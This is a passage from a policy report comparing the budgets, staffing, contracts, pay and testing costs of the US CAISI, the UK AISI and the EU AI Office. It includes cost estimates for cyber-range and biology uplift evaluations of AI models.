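Obernolte has a second, much broader proposal with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) has a section on CAISI, but it would also override many state AI laws and set safety rules for the most advanced models. Those other parts could make it harder to pass than a bill about CAISI alone. They released it on 2 June as a discussion draft without a bill number, an earlier stage than H.R. 9363 has reached. The clearest public record of the $100 million is Obernolte's withdrawn amendment to the committee's bill, although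 people often associate the sum with this draft.

A Senate bill, S. 3952, would also establish the center in law. According to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would extend NIST's power to hire critical technical experts until 2035 and require audits by government watchdogs.

All three proposals have little time left, because they will lapse if they do not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors could reintroduce the same text, but committees would have to start over. The appropriation is therefore CAISI's more realistic route to a larger budget in fiscal 2027.

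### Who runs the center

CAISI got a new director in April 2026, who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director. The Senate confirmed Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University, as head of NIST on 18 May, according to the House Science Committee.

Meanwhile, the White House gained influence over the center. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported in October that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, around the time its first director was dismissed. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Under the transfer plan, three senior CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House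 official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In the same month, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy.

None of these changes moves CAISI's money. Congress appropriates it to NIST, and the 2027 request would keep it there. Kratsios's office could not easily replace that money, because its entire budget is just under $8 million, less than CAISI's, and pays for about 33 staff. Transferring the whole center would raise the question of which agency should receive its appropriation. The study in the House bill would cover moving CAISI to another part of the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency there.

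Some observers told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House might bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. Kratsios told Obernolte at the July hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". But CAISI has no permanent director, so it has nobody whose main job is to argue for an increase in Congress and, if it comes, to decide whom to hire first.

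## The EU AI Office's budget and spending

The EU AI Office publishes no annual budget, and the EU budget includes its costs in much bigger totals. The staff of its AI Safety unit and its main testing contracts together probably cost between €7 million and €11 million a year, an estimate based on headcounts and one large tender. That is close to CAISI's whole annual budget of $10 million and far below AISI's £60 million.

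### Why there is no budget line

The office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy. The EU pays Commission officials from a general administration heading that covers every department, so the heading does not show what a single office costs. The office buys most of its technical work with money from EU spending programmes. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* traces the office's largest known purchase of testing services to the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology across the EU.

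The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions €200 million from Digital Europe and the research programme Horizon Europe, to be invested by the end of 2027 in developing AI tools for cyber defence and making AI systems more secure. This money does not belong in a budget for testing models, though the projects are easy to mistake for testing.

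Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives a starting budget of €46.5 million ($55 million) for the whole office, citing the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. That is less than half of the £100 million ($135 million) that AISI began with. If the €46.5 million had to last from the office's opening in June 2024 to the end of 2027, when the EU's current long-term budget runs out, the office would have about €13 million a year. It is unclear whether the sum includes salaries, or how much of it was for the units that promote AI.

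The office spends roughly €7 million to €11 million a year on testing. At Transformer's exchange rates, that is $8 million to $13 million, or between a tenth and a sixth of AISI's £60 million. The AI Safety unit has about 40 people, who would cost €4 million to €8 million a year, assuming an all-in cost of €100,000 to €200,000 each. The office's main testing contracts add about €3 million. The estimate leaves out any computing or smaller contracts that the office pays for separately, but includes people in the unit who never run a test.

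### How many people test models

At most about 40 people work in the office's unit that tests models, out of a total headcount often quoted as 140 or more.

| What the figure counts | People | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whole office | More than 140 | 2026, before August |
| The two units that carry out the AI Act | 71 | Summer 2026 |
| AI Safety unit, according to the Commission | Over 40 | 2026, before August |
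| AI Safety unit, according to press reports | 36 to about 40 | July to September 2026 |
| Further posts expected in the two units | About 40 | During 2027 |

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, gave its figures in answer to a question from a member of the European Parliament. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that Virkkunen also said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission's website gives a lower total for the office, "more than 125", but both totals are minimums and the website may be out of date.

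Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. This is almost certainly the AI Safety unit. The figure may be lower than Virkkunen's because a few people have left since her reply, or because she included temporary staff. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times counted about 40 in late September. The difference is too small to affect any comparison with London.

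Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 staff across the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit, which handles the legal side of the Act. About half of the office's staff therefore work outside these two units.

Even within the AI Safety unit, not everybody tests models. If "most" of the unit's 40 people means at least 21, then between 21 and 40 of them have technical backgrounds, or 15 to 29 percent of the office. They spend some of their time reading what companies submit, because the office has to judge whether a company has identified its model's risks and done enough to reduce them. The number who spend most of their week building or running tests could easily be below 20.

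The 40 expected posts would raise the two units from 71 people to about 111. If the Commission split them evenly between the units, the AI Safety unit would grow to about 60. Politis described the posts as contract positions. The office's duties are growing too, and it now supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 more staff to handle such central enforcement and to run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out new systems. The 53 posts may include some of the 40, so adding the two figures could count some posts twice. Most of the 53 staff might not test advanced models.

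### Axel Voss's comparison with the UK

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, has complained about the office's size since its first year. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), he counted about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on carrying out the Act. He wrote that AISI had more than 150, so one country had five times the EU's capacity for overseeing AI and "does not even have a law to implement".

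In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would employ more than 140 people when it began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). If Voss's figure of 85 was right, the office was still at least 55 people short six months later. Virkkunen's reply put the staff at "more than 140" in 2026, so the office may have needed up to two years to reach the announced size.

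The ratio of five to one is less reliable. Voss compared all of AISI's staff, including its policy and support teams, with only part of the AI Office. Comparing the whole of both bodies gives a ratio of less than two to one, but that overstates the EU's relevant staff, because the office's total includes people who promote AI in hospitals and factories. Voss's comparison is more sensible, but the 30 AI Office staff he counted included lawyers and policy specialists, and not all of AISI's 150 staff ran tests.

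By the summer of 2026 the two units had 71 people, more than twice the number Voss counted as working on the Act. If AISI still had 150 people, the ratio of its staff to theirs would have fallen to about two to one. The gap in technical staff is probably wider, because AISI has more than 100 and the AI Safety unit has 21 to 40, a ratio of between 2.5 and five to one. The Commission's figures therefore support Voss's complaint about testing more than his complaint about the office as a whole.

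Voss wanted the two units to have more than 200 people by the end of 2025, the number Virkkunen had promised for enforcing the EU's law on online platforms. In mid-2026 they had about a third of that, and the expected posts would bring them to only a little over half. Uuk reported that in autumn 2026 Voss told a POLITICO podcast that enforcement was still "not on the level" he wanted. Eight think tanks have made a smaller request in an open letter, described in AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), which calls for the team of 36 to grow to 160 by 2030.

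Neither target comes with a public calculation of how many models the extra staff would test. Voss's comparison also leaves out help from outside the office. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own science service, works with the office on testing methods, and the two wrote a paper in *Science* on how much testing is enough, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). Above all, the office can pay other organisations to build and run tests.

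### The €9 million tender

In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for six contracts, or lots, to provide technical help with AI safety. They are worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five cover different risks, and the sixth is for software to test AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the value of each contract.

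| Lot | Value | Per year, if spread over three years | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | €600,000 | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | €667,000 | – |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | €600,000 | – |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | €400,000 | FAR.AI (as subcontractor) |
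| 5. Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | €400,000 | Technopolis Group (leader) and partners |
| 6. Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | €360,000 | – |
| Total | €9.08 million | €3.03 million | |

The values come from the tender, and the winners may have bid less. The three-year duration is confirmed for the first lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) announced that the non-profit and its partners would work with the office "over the next three years". The fifth lot began with a meeting in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The other lots probably follow a similar timetable.

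The tender is worth about €3 million ($3.5 million) a year, less than the $6 million that CAISI wants to add to its spending on contracts and other services in 2027. The lot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is worth €600,000 a year, which would pay for three to six full-time specialists at the costs assumed above. Six organisations share that money, and part of it has to cover studies in which human experts attempt the same tasks as the model, to give testers a baseline for the model's score.

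SamuelK, who works for a company that helps bidders, complained that EU contracts for AI work usually went to "the same standard consultants", who knew the paperwork but not the subject. The known winners only partly fit this description. Technopolis Group is a consultancy that had already helped the office prepare its code of practice for AI companies, but its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. FAR.AI and SecureBio specialise in testing AI.

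The contractors were about a year into the work by late 2026. Their announcements describe plans, and there is no public record of what they had delivered. The lack of publications is weak evidence of slow progress, because the Commission asked for new tests that would remain private. Developers could train their models on the questions if they could see them.

### Buying tests instead of running them

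A copy of the tender notice, the European Commission's *Belgija*, describes what the office wanted to buy. For each type of risk, contractors hold workshops with the office to work out how a model could cause harm and what test result should count as a warning. They then build private tests, adapt public ones and write a standard procedure for reporting the results. The office can also order more complex work, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

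This lets the office use rare skills without creating a permanent post for each. SecureBio (2026) will supply its existing Virology Capabilities Test, whereas a newly hired official would have to start from scratch. It will also build new tests for biological threats that current ones miss, and compare models' scores with those of experts.

But contracts also take time. The Commission opened the tender in May 2025 and accepted bids until 25 August. Work on the fifth lot began in January 2026, eight months after the tender opened. The office can now order tests quickly under these contracts, as long as the Commission foresaw the need in spring 2025.

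Suppliers can also run short of people. SecureBio already had a contract with CAISI when it won its share of the EU work. Two governments that buy from the same specialists save money by sharing tests, but they may compete for the same few people's time. If they do, a larger EU budget would raise the price of an evaluation before it increased the number of evaluations.

The office still needs its own experts to specify tests, choose between bids and recognise poor work. If a contractor reports that a model gave no useful help with a weapon, an official must be able to tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or ran out of computing time. The Commission also cannot let a contractor decide on a fine or restriction.

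Some outside tests cost the office no contract money. Under the code of practice, companies with the most advanced models have to use qualified independent evaluators and send the office any reports that result. This moves the cost of testing to the companies, but it also makes the evaluators depend on them for their fees. The office is therefore working on a system for scoring evaluators on their skill and independence, which it discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Only people who understand testing can apply such a system well, so the unit has to spend staff time even on reports it does not pay for.

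The office has planned another workshop for January 2027, on evaluators who work inside an AI company for long periods with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists the evaluators' qualifications and their right to publish among the topics, but not who would pay them.

The Commission also wants more evaluators in Europe, because most of the leading independent ones are based elsewhere. It plans to fund an "EU evaluation capacity", separate from the AI Office, that would test models for cyber and other risks and inform the office's work. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected start date but does not give a budget. If choosing an operator takes eight months, as the 2025 tender did, the Commission would have to open the call by about April 2027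 for the work to start by the end of that year.

The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Joint Research Centre are to build a separate testing platform for organisations that want to find out whether AI can help them defend their networks. The organisations will pay their own costs, and the platform will not add to the office's capacity.

The office has been able to demand information and access from developers since August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. With more money, it could order more tests almost immediately under its existing contracts, if their terms allow. However, the size of its unit, about 40 people, would still limit how many of the results it could check and act on.

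## What a test costs in labour, contracts and compute

Running the AI model is the cheapest part of most tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy cost $168, while the skilled labour to build the network probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Studies with human volunteers cost even more, because volunteers who have learned the task are no longer novices and cannot help test the next model.

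Labour is the hardest part to price. At the £200,000 a year assumed above for a member of AISI's technical staff ($270,000 at $1.35 to the pound), an hour of skilled work costs about $150. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which has estimated the cost of a larger CAISI, assumes about $350,000 a year. Using that figure instead would raise the labour costs of every test by about 30 percent.

### An automated question set

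In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used AISI's Inspect software to test models on several sets of biology questions. The models had to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Human experts provided a baseline, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

Suppose a testing body writes 300 such questions. If each takes a specialist four hours to write and check, the writing costs $180,000. Having three experts answer every question would add between $34,000 and $68,000. If a model uses 5,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per answer, and a token costs what it did on Zero Energy, running the set ten times would cost about $35. Token prices vary widely, but at ten times that price the runs would still cost only about $350. Having two employees spend a week checking the set-up and reading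 a sample of the answers would cost $12,000.

The four hours are a guess. Halving them would still leave the writing thousands of times more expensive than one round of model use.

### The test on Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate parts, for corporate work, management and research, and protections such as single sign-on and software that monitors individual computers for attacks. The model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI told it to take control of the Windows computers in the research part and gave it no further guidance.

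| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

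Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Nobody defended the network, and its software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI also turned off one of Windows' security features because it worked badly on the simulated computers. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the old equipment that companies accumulate, though the lack of old equipment may have made the task harder in some ways, because neglected equipment often has weaknesses.

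The result is therefore good evidence that these models can break into a small, carefully built network when nobody is watching, but weaker evidence about whether they could break into a company with a security team. Testing them against human defenders would mostly take labour. Two defenders on duty around the clock for the four days of GPT-6.2 Astra's test would have cost about $29,000, or 14 times as much as the model's 12 attempts. AI defenders might cost much less, but somebody would have to build and test them.

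### What it cost to build the network

AISI and SpecterOps took five months on Zero Energy. If the equivalent of five people worked on it full-time, the labour cost about $560,000. The figure would be $110,000 for one person and $1.1 million for ten. The true cost could be outside this range, because SpecterOps may charge far more than AISI's own staff cost.

The network cost an estimated $560,000 to build, which would pay for 12 attempts by each of about 280 models with the same running costs as GPT-6.2 Astra. The two successful models were GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra. Their attempts, including the 11 that GPT-6 Astra completed, cost roughly $6,700 in total, or 1.2 percent of the estimated building cost. Even if one person built the network alone, their attempts cost only 6 percent as much as the building work.

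Analysis also costs more than model use. AISI published its results 18 days after GPT-6.2 Astra's last attempt. If four people spent the 11 working days in between checking transcripts and writing, their labour would have cost about $54,000.

A body can buy a ready-made network instead of building its own. SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones, and can host many copies at once, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. Ready-made networks probably cost much less than custom ones because several customers share the expense of building them. However, they are less secret, and a developer that has bought the same scenario could train its model on it.

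The EU AI Office's €2 million contract for cyber tests would pay for about four networks like Zero Energy at the estimated price, leaving nothing for the workshops and reports it also covers.

### Studies with human volunteers

The largest public laboratory study of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and split them at random into two groups, as described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Both groups could search the internet, but only one could use AI models. Over eight weeks, the volunteers attempted five tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus.

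The study held 39 four-hour sessions, and the average volunteer attended 37, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours. At an assumed $25 an hour, that is $570,000 before completion bonuses. The study also needed a laboratory with safety controls, an ethics review, an independent statistician, and two coordinators to carry samples so that the people judging the results would not know which group each sample came from. Five full-time staff from the start of the trial to the paper's publication, almost eight months later, would add $900,000. The whole study may have cost $1.5 million or more before rent and materials.

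AI use was a tiny part of this. No volunteer used more than 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, so the 77 people with AI access used at most 108 million between them. By comparison, the median attempt on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens.

The study's main result was inconclusive. Of the volunteers with AI, 5.2 percent finished the three core tasks, against 6.6 percent of those without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40 and 19 percent. With so few successes, the study had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard sample-size formula suggests that raising that chance to 80 percent would take at least 600 volunteers, whose pay alone would come to about $2.3 million.

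Studies of planning and other computer work are cheaper. Zhang and colleagues had ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answer biology questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training do longer tasks of up to 13 hours. Even if the ten worked full-time, the two groups together spent at most about 4,000 hours, less than a fifth of the laboratory study's total.

The two studies measured different skills, so the cheaper one cannot replace the other. Someone who can answer questions about an experiment may still fail to carry it out. But Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat the novices using them. For written tasks, a body with little money could therefore run the automated questions first and recruit volunteers only if the model did well.

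Most of the labour figures in this comparison are estimates:

| Test | Building cost | Labour for each further model | Model use for each further model | Outside help | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions (hypothetical) | $210,000–$250,000 | $12,000 | $35–$350 | Subject experts | Perhaps months to write, a week to run |
| Zero Energy | About $560,000 | About $54,000 | $2,000–$5,000 | SpecterOps; security review by the National Cyber Security Centre | Five months to build, four days to run, 18 days to publish |
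| Laboratory study | Laboratory and study design, not estimated | About $1.5 million | At most 108 million tokens | Ethics board, statistician, suppliers | Eight weeks to run, six months to publish |

A laboratory study is also hard to fit into the few days or weeks that a developer allows before a launch. Two new models came out while Hong and colleagues' study was running, one of them four days before it ended. Evaluation bodies can instead run such studies rarely and update them with cheaper methods. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the volunteers' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the original result may already understate how much AI helps a novice.

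One laboratory study on this scale would use up most of the EU AI Office's three-year, €1.8 million ($2.1 million) contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests.

### Whether compute limits the three bodies

For AISI, the cost of model use is unlikely to be the main limit. If it tested 30 models in a year, about as many as it has tested in its whole history, on ten networks with 12 attempts each, model use would cost about $600,000 at $168 an attempt. That is less than 1 percent of AISI's £60 million budget, 6 percent of CAISI's $10 million, and between 5 and 8 percent of what the AI Office spends on testing. IFP's plan for CAISI sets aside a similar share for compute, 8 percent of staff and overhead costs. At GPT-6 Astra's $429 an attempt, the same tests would cost $1.5 million, or about 15 percent of CAISI's budget.

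Repeating a test is cheap compared with building it, and often worthwhile. An earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat The Last Ones, an older AISI network, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points either way would take roughly 80 attempts. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token test on one of its networks at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, 80 attempts would cost about $7,000. With the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 per test, they would cost less than $100.

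Longer tasks would take up a larger share of each body's budget, above all CAISI's. If each attempt took ten times as many tokens as Zero Energy, the programme of 30 models and ten networks would cost $6 million, which is 60 percent of CAISI's budget but only 7 percent of AISI's. Falling prices might offset some of this. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job as GPT-6 Astra for 61 percent less.

But time might be a tighter limit than money. At the same speed, an attempt ten times as long would take more than six days, longer than AISI's whole test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Even the 12 actual attempts add up to about 185 hours, so AISI must have run some of them at the same time. Running attempts in parallel requires several copies of the network and the servers to host them, which the $168 does not include.

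Free credits from developers would save a testing body little on work like this. Twelve attempts on Zero Energy cost as much as about 13 hours of one engineer's time, and the credits promised to the UK's biosecurity lab would pay for 1.6 million attempts at the same price. Credits would be more useful for research that needs thousands of long runs, such as experiments to find the set-up in which a model performs best. But credits could leave a body dependent on the company it is testing, particularly if the company limits how many requests the testers can send per hour.

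Public supercomputers cannot run closed models without the developer's files, but they can help evaluators retrain open-weight models, for instance to find out how easily somebody could remove the safeguards. Retraining takes much more computing power than ordinary runs of these models, which are already cheap, as DeepSeek's price shows. Using government machines also keeps secret test questions away from outside companies.

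EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that AISI planned 12 attempts at Zero Energy with GPT-6 Astra, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem, not a shortage of compute, ended the last one early. A public body that did run out of compute might simply report a low score. AISI acknowledged that a larger budget could improve results on Zero Energy. This matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt and might have succeeded with more tokens. The two Astra models succeeded in every attempt they finished, so more compute could have made them faster but could not have raised their scores.

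### How long a test stays useful

IFP expects most of CAISI's early technical work to go into building tests. It argues that these tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so CAISI could hire engineers to build the tests and later move them to running the tests.

AISI's networks have not lasted that long. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company. A later version beat it in 6 of 10 attempts and beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10. AISI built a series of harder networks in response, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). By mid-November, about seven months after the first success on The Last Ones, models had beaten the hardest of these too. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief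 executive, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

A network takes months to build, so its designers have to guess how capable models will be when it is ready. If the network is too easy, the best models beat it on first use, as happened with Zero Energy. If it is so hard that every model fails, evaluators learn little about which one is more dangerous.

Question sets also become less useful as models improve. SecureBio is to supply its Virology Capabilities Test to the EU AI Office, but Zhang and colleagues report that a leading model had already outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on it. The office can still use the test to check whether a new model has passed that level, but the test is less useful for measuring how far beyond it the model has gone.

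IFP's assumption is more reasonable for some other tests. For example, CAISI checks foreign models for political propaganda, and asking the same questions every year makes changes easier to see. Even a network that models have beaten is still somewhat useful. The Last Ones can still measure open-weight models, which trail the best closed models on it by about seven months. Results on Zero Energy distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models, and the time taken distinguishes those two from each other.

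Some cyber tests have also stayed useful longer than others. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model averaged 100 percent on the company's short network-attack challenges, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges about avoiding detection, the score rose only from 51 to 52 percent.

New material can sometimes make an old test hard again. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of skill with software flaws, but 39 percent on a version that used only flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post citing OpenAI's figures. Updating a list of flaws is probably much cheaper than building a new network. But the list would need frequent updates, because the flaws would soon stop being recent.

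### The yearly cost of replacing tests

The yearly building cost of a current set of tests is

*n* × *B* / *L*,

where *n* is the number of tests in the set, *B* is the cost of building one and *L* is its useful life in years. Halving the useful life doubles the cost. For ten networks at $560,000 each, the figures are:

| Useful life | New networks a year | Yearly building cost | Share of CAISI's $10 million | Share of AISI's £60 million |
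|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 2 | $1.1 million | 11% | 1% |
| Two years | 5 | $2.8 million | 28% | 3% |
| One year | 10 | $5.6 million | 56% | 7% |
| Six months | 20 | $11.2 million | 112% | 14% |

AISI could afford any of these. CAISI could keep ten networks current on its present budget if they lasted for years, as IFP expects, but if they lasted only six months, replacing them would cost more than its entire budget. Ten is an arbitrary number, and CAISI could manage with fewer or share some with AISI. Replacements might also cost less than the originals if engineers could reuse parts of them. If reuse halved the cost, replacing networks every year would cost the same per year as replacing them every two years without reuse. But each replacement has to be harder than the network before it, which probably adds work.

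A shorter test life would also disrupt IFP's staffing plan. In its $84 million budget for CAISI, developing tests and standards costs $24.6 million a year, while running tests and monitoring the field costs $13.7 million. Because these are annual sums, the total might not have to rise. But the engineers who built the first set of tests would have to start on the next one, and CAISI would need other people to run the tests.

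If replacing one network takes five people five months, replacing ten every year would occupy about 21 full-time engineers. That is more than CAISI's entire staff, if the estimate of about 16 employees is right. The 25 full-time equivalents it requested for 2027 would be enough, leaving about four for all its other work.

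## Hiring and keeping skilled staff

CAISI would struggle to recruit 21 such engineers at the salaries it can offer. It advertises at most about $197,000 a year and AISI's top package is worth almost the same, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn $1 million or more, according to Transformer. The EU AI Office offers less than either. More money could narrow the gap where pay rules allow it, but would do less about the shortage of people who know how to test advanced models.

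### What the jobs pay

In September 2026, AISI was recruiting researchers and engineers to attack the safeguards of leading models. Its advert, *Misuse Red Team*, offered most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. AISI can pay this because the job falls outside the framework that normally sets pay for digital and technology staff in the British civil service. AISI adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary, and at the highest level this allowance makes up £70,395 of the £145,000. AISI also pays 28.97 percent of the base salary into a pension, so an employee at that level costs it about £167,000 before payroll tax and overhead.

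The exemption makes a large difference to pay. The Alan Turing Institute's *Research Engineer* (2026) advert offered £45,505 to £51,465 for an engineer in a unit that studies AI-enabled cyberattacks as part of another government programme. Pay at AISI's lowest level starts 26 percent above the top of that range.

But AISI's pay has not risen for at least two years. In 2024, an AI Safety Institute advert for levels 5 and 6 offered £105,000 to £135,000, the same range as in 2026. The top package was already £145,000 in 2025, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* listing. Since then AISI has raised the base salary at that level by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount. This increased the pension contribution, but the pay buys less each year as prices rise.

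CAISI's problem is a limit on pay. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* notice of December 2025 listed a top salary of $195,200, which was that year's Washington maximum for GS-15, the highest grade on the main US federal pay scale. Two months later, NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) listed a range of $121,785 to $197,200. IFP argues that CAISI needs to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than this. It could do so through NIST's special authorities for senior scientific posts, or by making appointments outside the normal competitive system.

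CAISI may be able to raise salaries without exceeding the ceiling. In its 2027 request, it budgeted an average of $203,000 per full-time employee for pay and benefits. If benefits add 30 percent to salaries, the average salary would be about $156,000. Under the current rules, CAISI could instead pay all 25 full-time equivalents $197,200, which would cost another $1.3 million a year including benefits, or 8 percent of the increase it requested.

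The EU AI Office plans to fill its next posts with contract agents, who are temporary staff on fixed pay grades. Its technology specialists will be in Function Group IV. The Joint Research Centre advertised a finance job in the same group at basic pay of €4,449 to €6,445 a month, on the July 2025 scale. Some of the office's earlier adverts offered more, and EU staff take home more than these figures suggest because they pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would count as good in almost any other sector but "they don't compete" with what AI experts can earn.

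| Employer | Advertised or reported pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | $88,000–$196,000 |
| CAISI, February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 | $122,000–$197,000 |
| EU AI Office, adverts seen in 2025 | – | $55,000–$120,000 |
| EU contract agents, Function Group IV, basic pay | €53,000–€77,000 | $63,000–$91,000 |
| Leading AI companies, 2025 | – | Can reach $1 million or far more |

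None of the three bodies could match the companies' pay. Paying 100 technical staff $1 million each would cost AISI about £74 million a year, more than its planned budget of £60 million. Ten such salaries would use up CAISI's $10 million in funding.

A smaller rise is affordable, at least in London. AISI could give each of 100 technical staff another £50,000 for £5 million a year plus payroll tax, or about 8 percent of its planned budget. The top package would then be worth $263,000. That would probably not win over many people with an OpenAI offer, but it might sway someone choosing between AISI and an ordinary software company. It is unclear how much AISI could raise pay without permission from the rest of government.

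### Why some people accept less

AISI has nevertheless recruited senior people from the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become its chief scientist, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that AISI took less than three months to hire people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies. AISI's US counterpart recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, about as quickly.

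AISI offers recruits some things that money cannot easily buy. In its advert, it promises access to several unreleased models, "ample compute", a direct line to the Prime Minister's office and freedom from pressure to ship products. University researchers rarely get to study a model before its release. AI company staff do, but they see only their employer's models and have less freedom to publish their findings. On AISI's *Careers* page, Irving described the work as "extremely motivating". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like "great startups within government".

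The EU AI Office has also attracted skilled staff, despite its lower pay. Simon Möller joined from Google, and Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford University and the think tank RAND, was the first member of its AI Safety unit.

These examples show that mission and access can outweigh pay for some people, but not how many. Employers publicise their best recruits, but nobody publishes how many candidates turned them down. The people who care most about the mission may also apply first, in which case a body that wants to double in size would have to hire others who care more about salary.

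### How long hiring takes

Hiring has been slowest in Brussels. The AI Office first advertised for technology specialists in March 2024. Nine months later it was still recruiting from that call, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). That call and another round in July eventually produced 27 specialists. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

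Senior posts took even longer to fill. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and Politis reported the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, about 19 months later. The AI Safety unit still had no head in autumn 2025, more than a year after the office opened.

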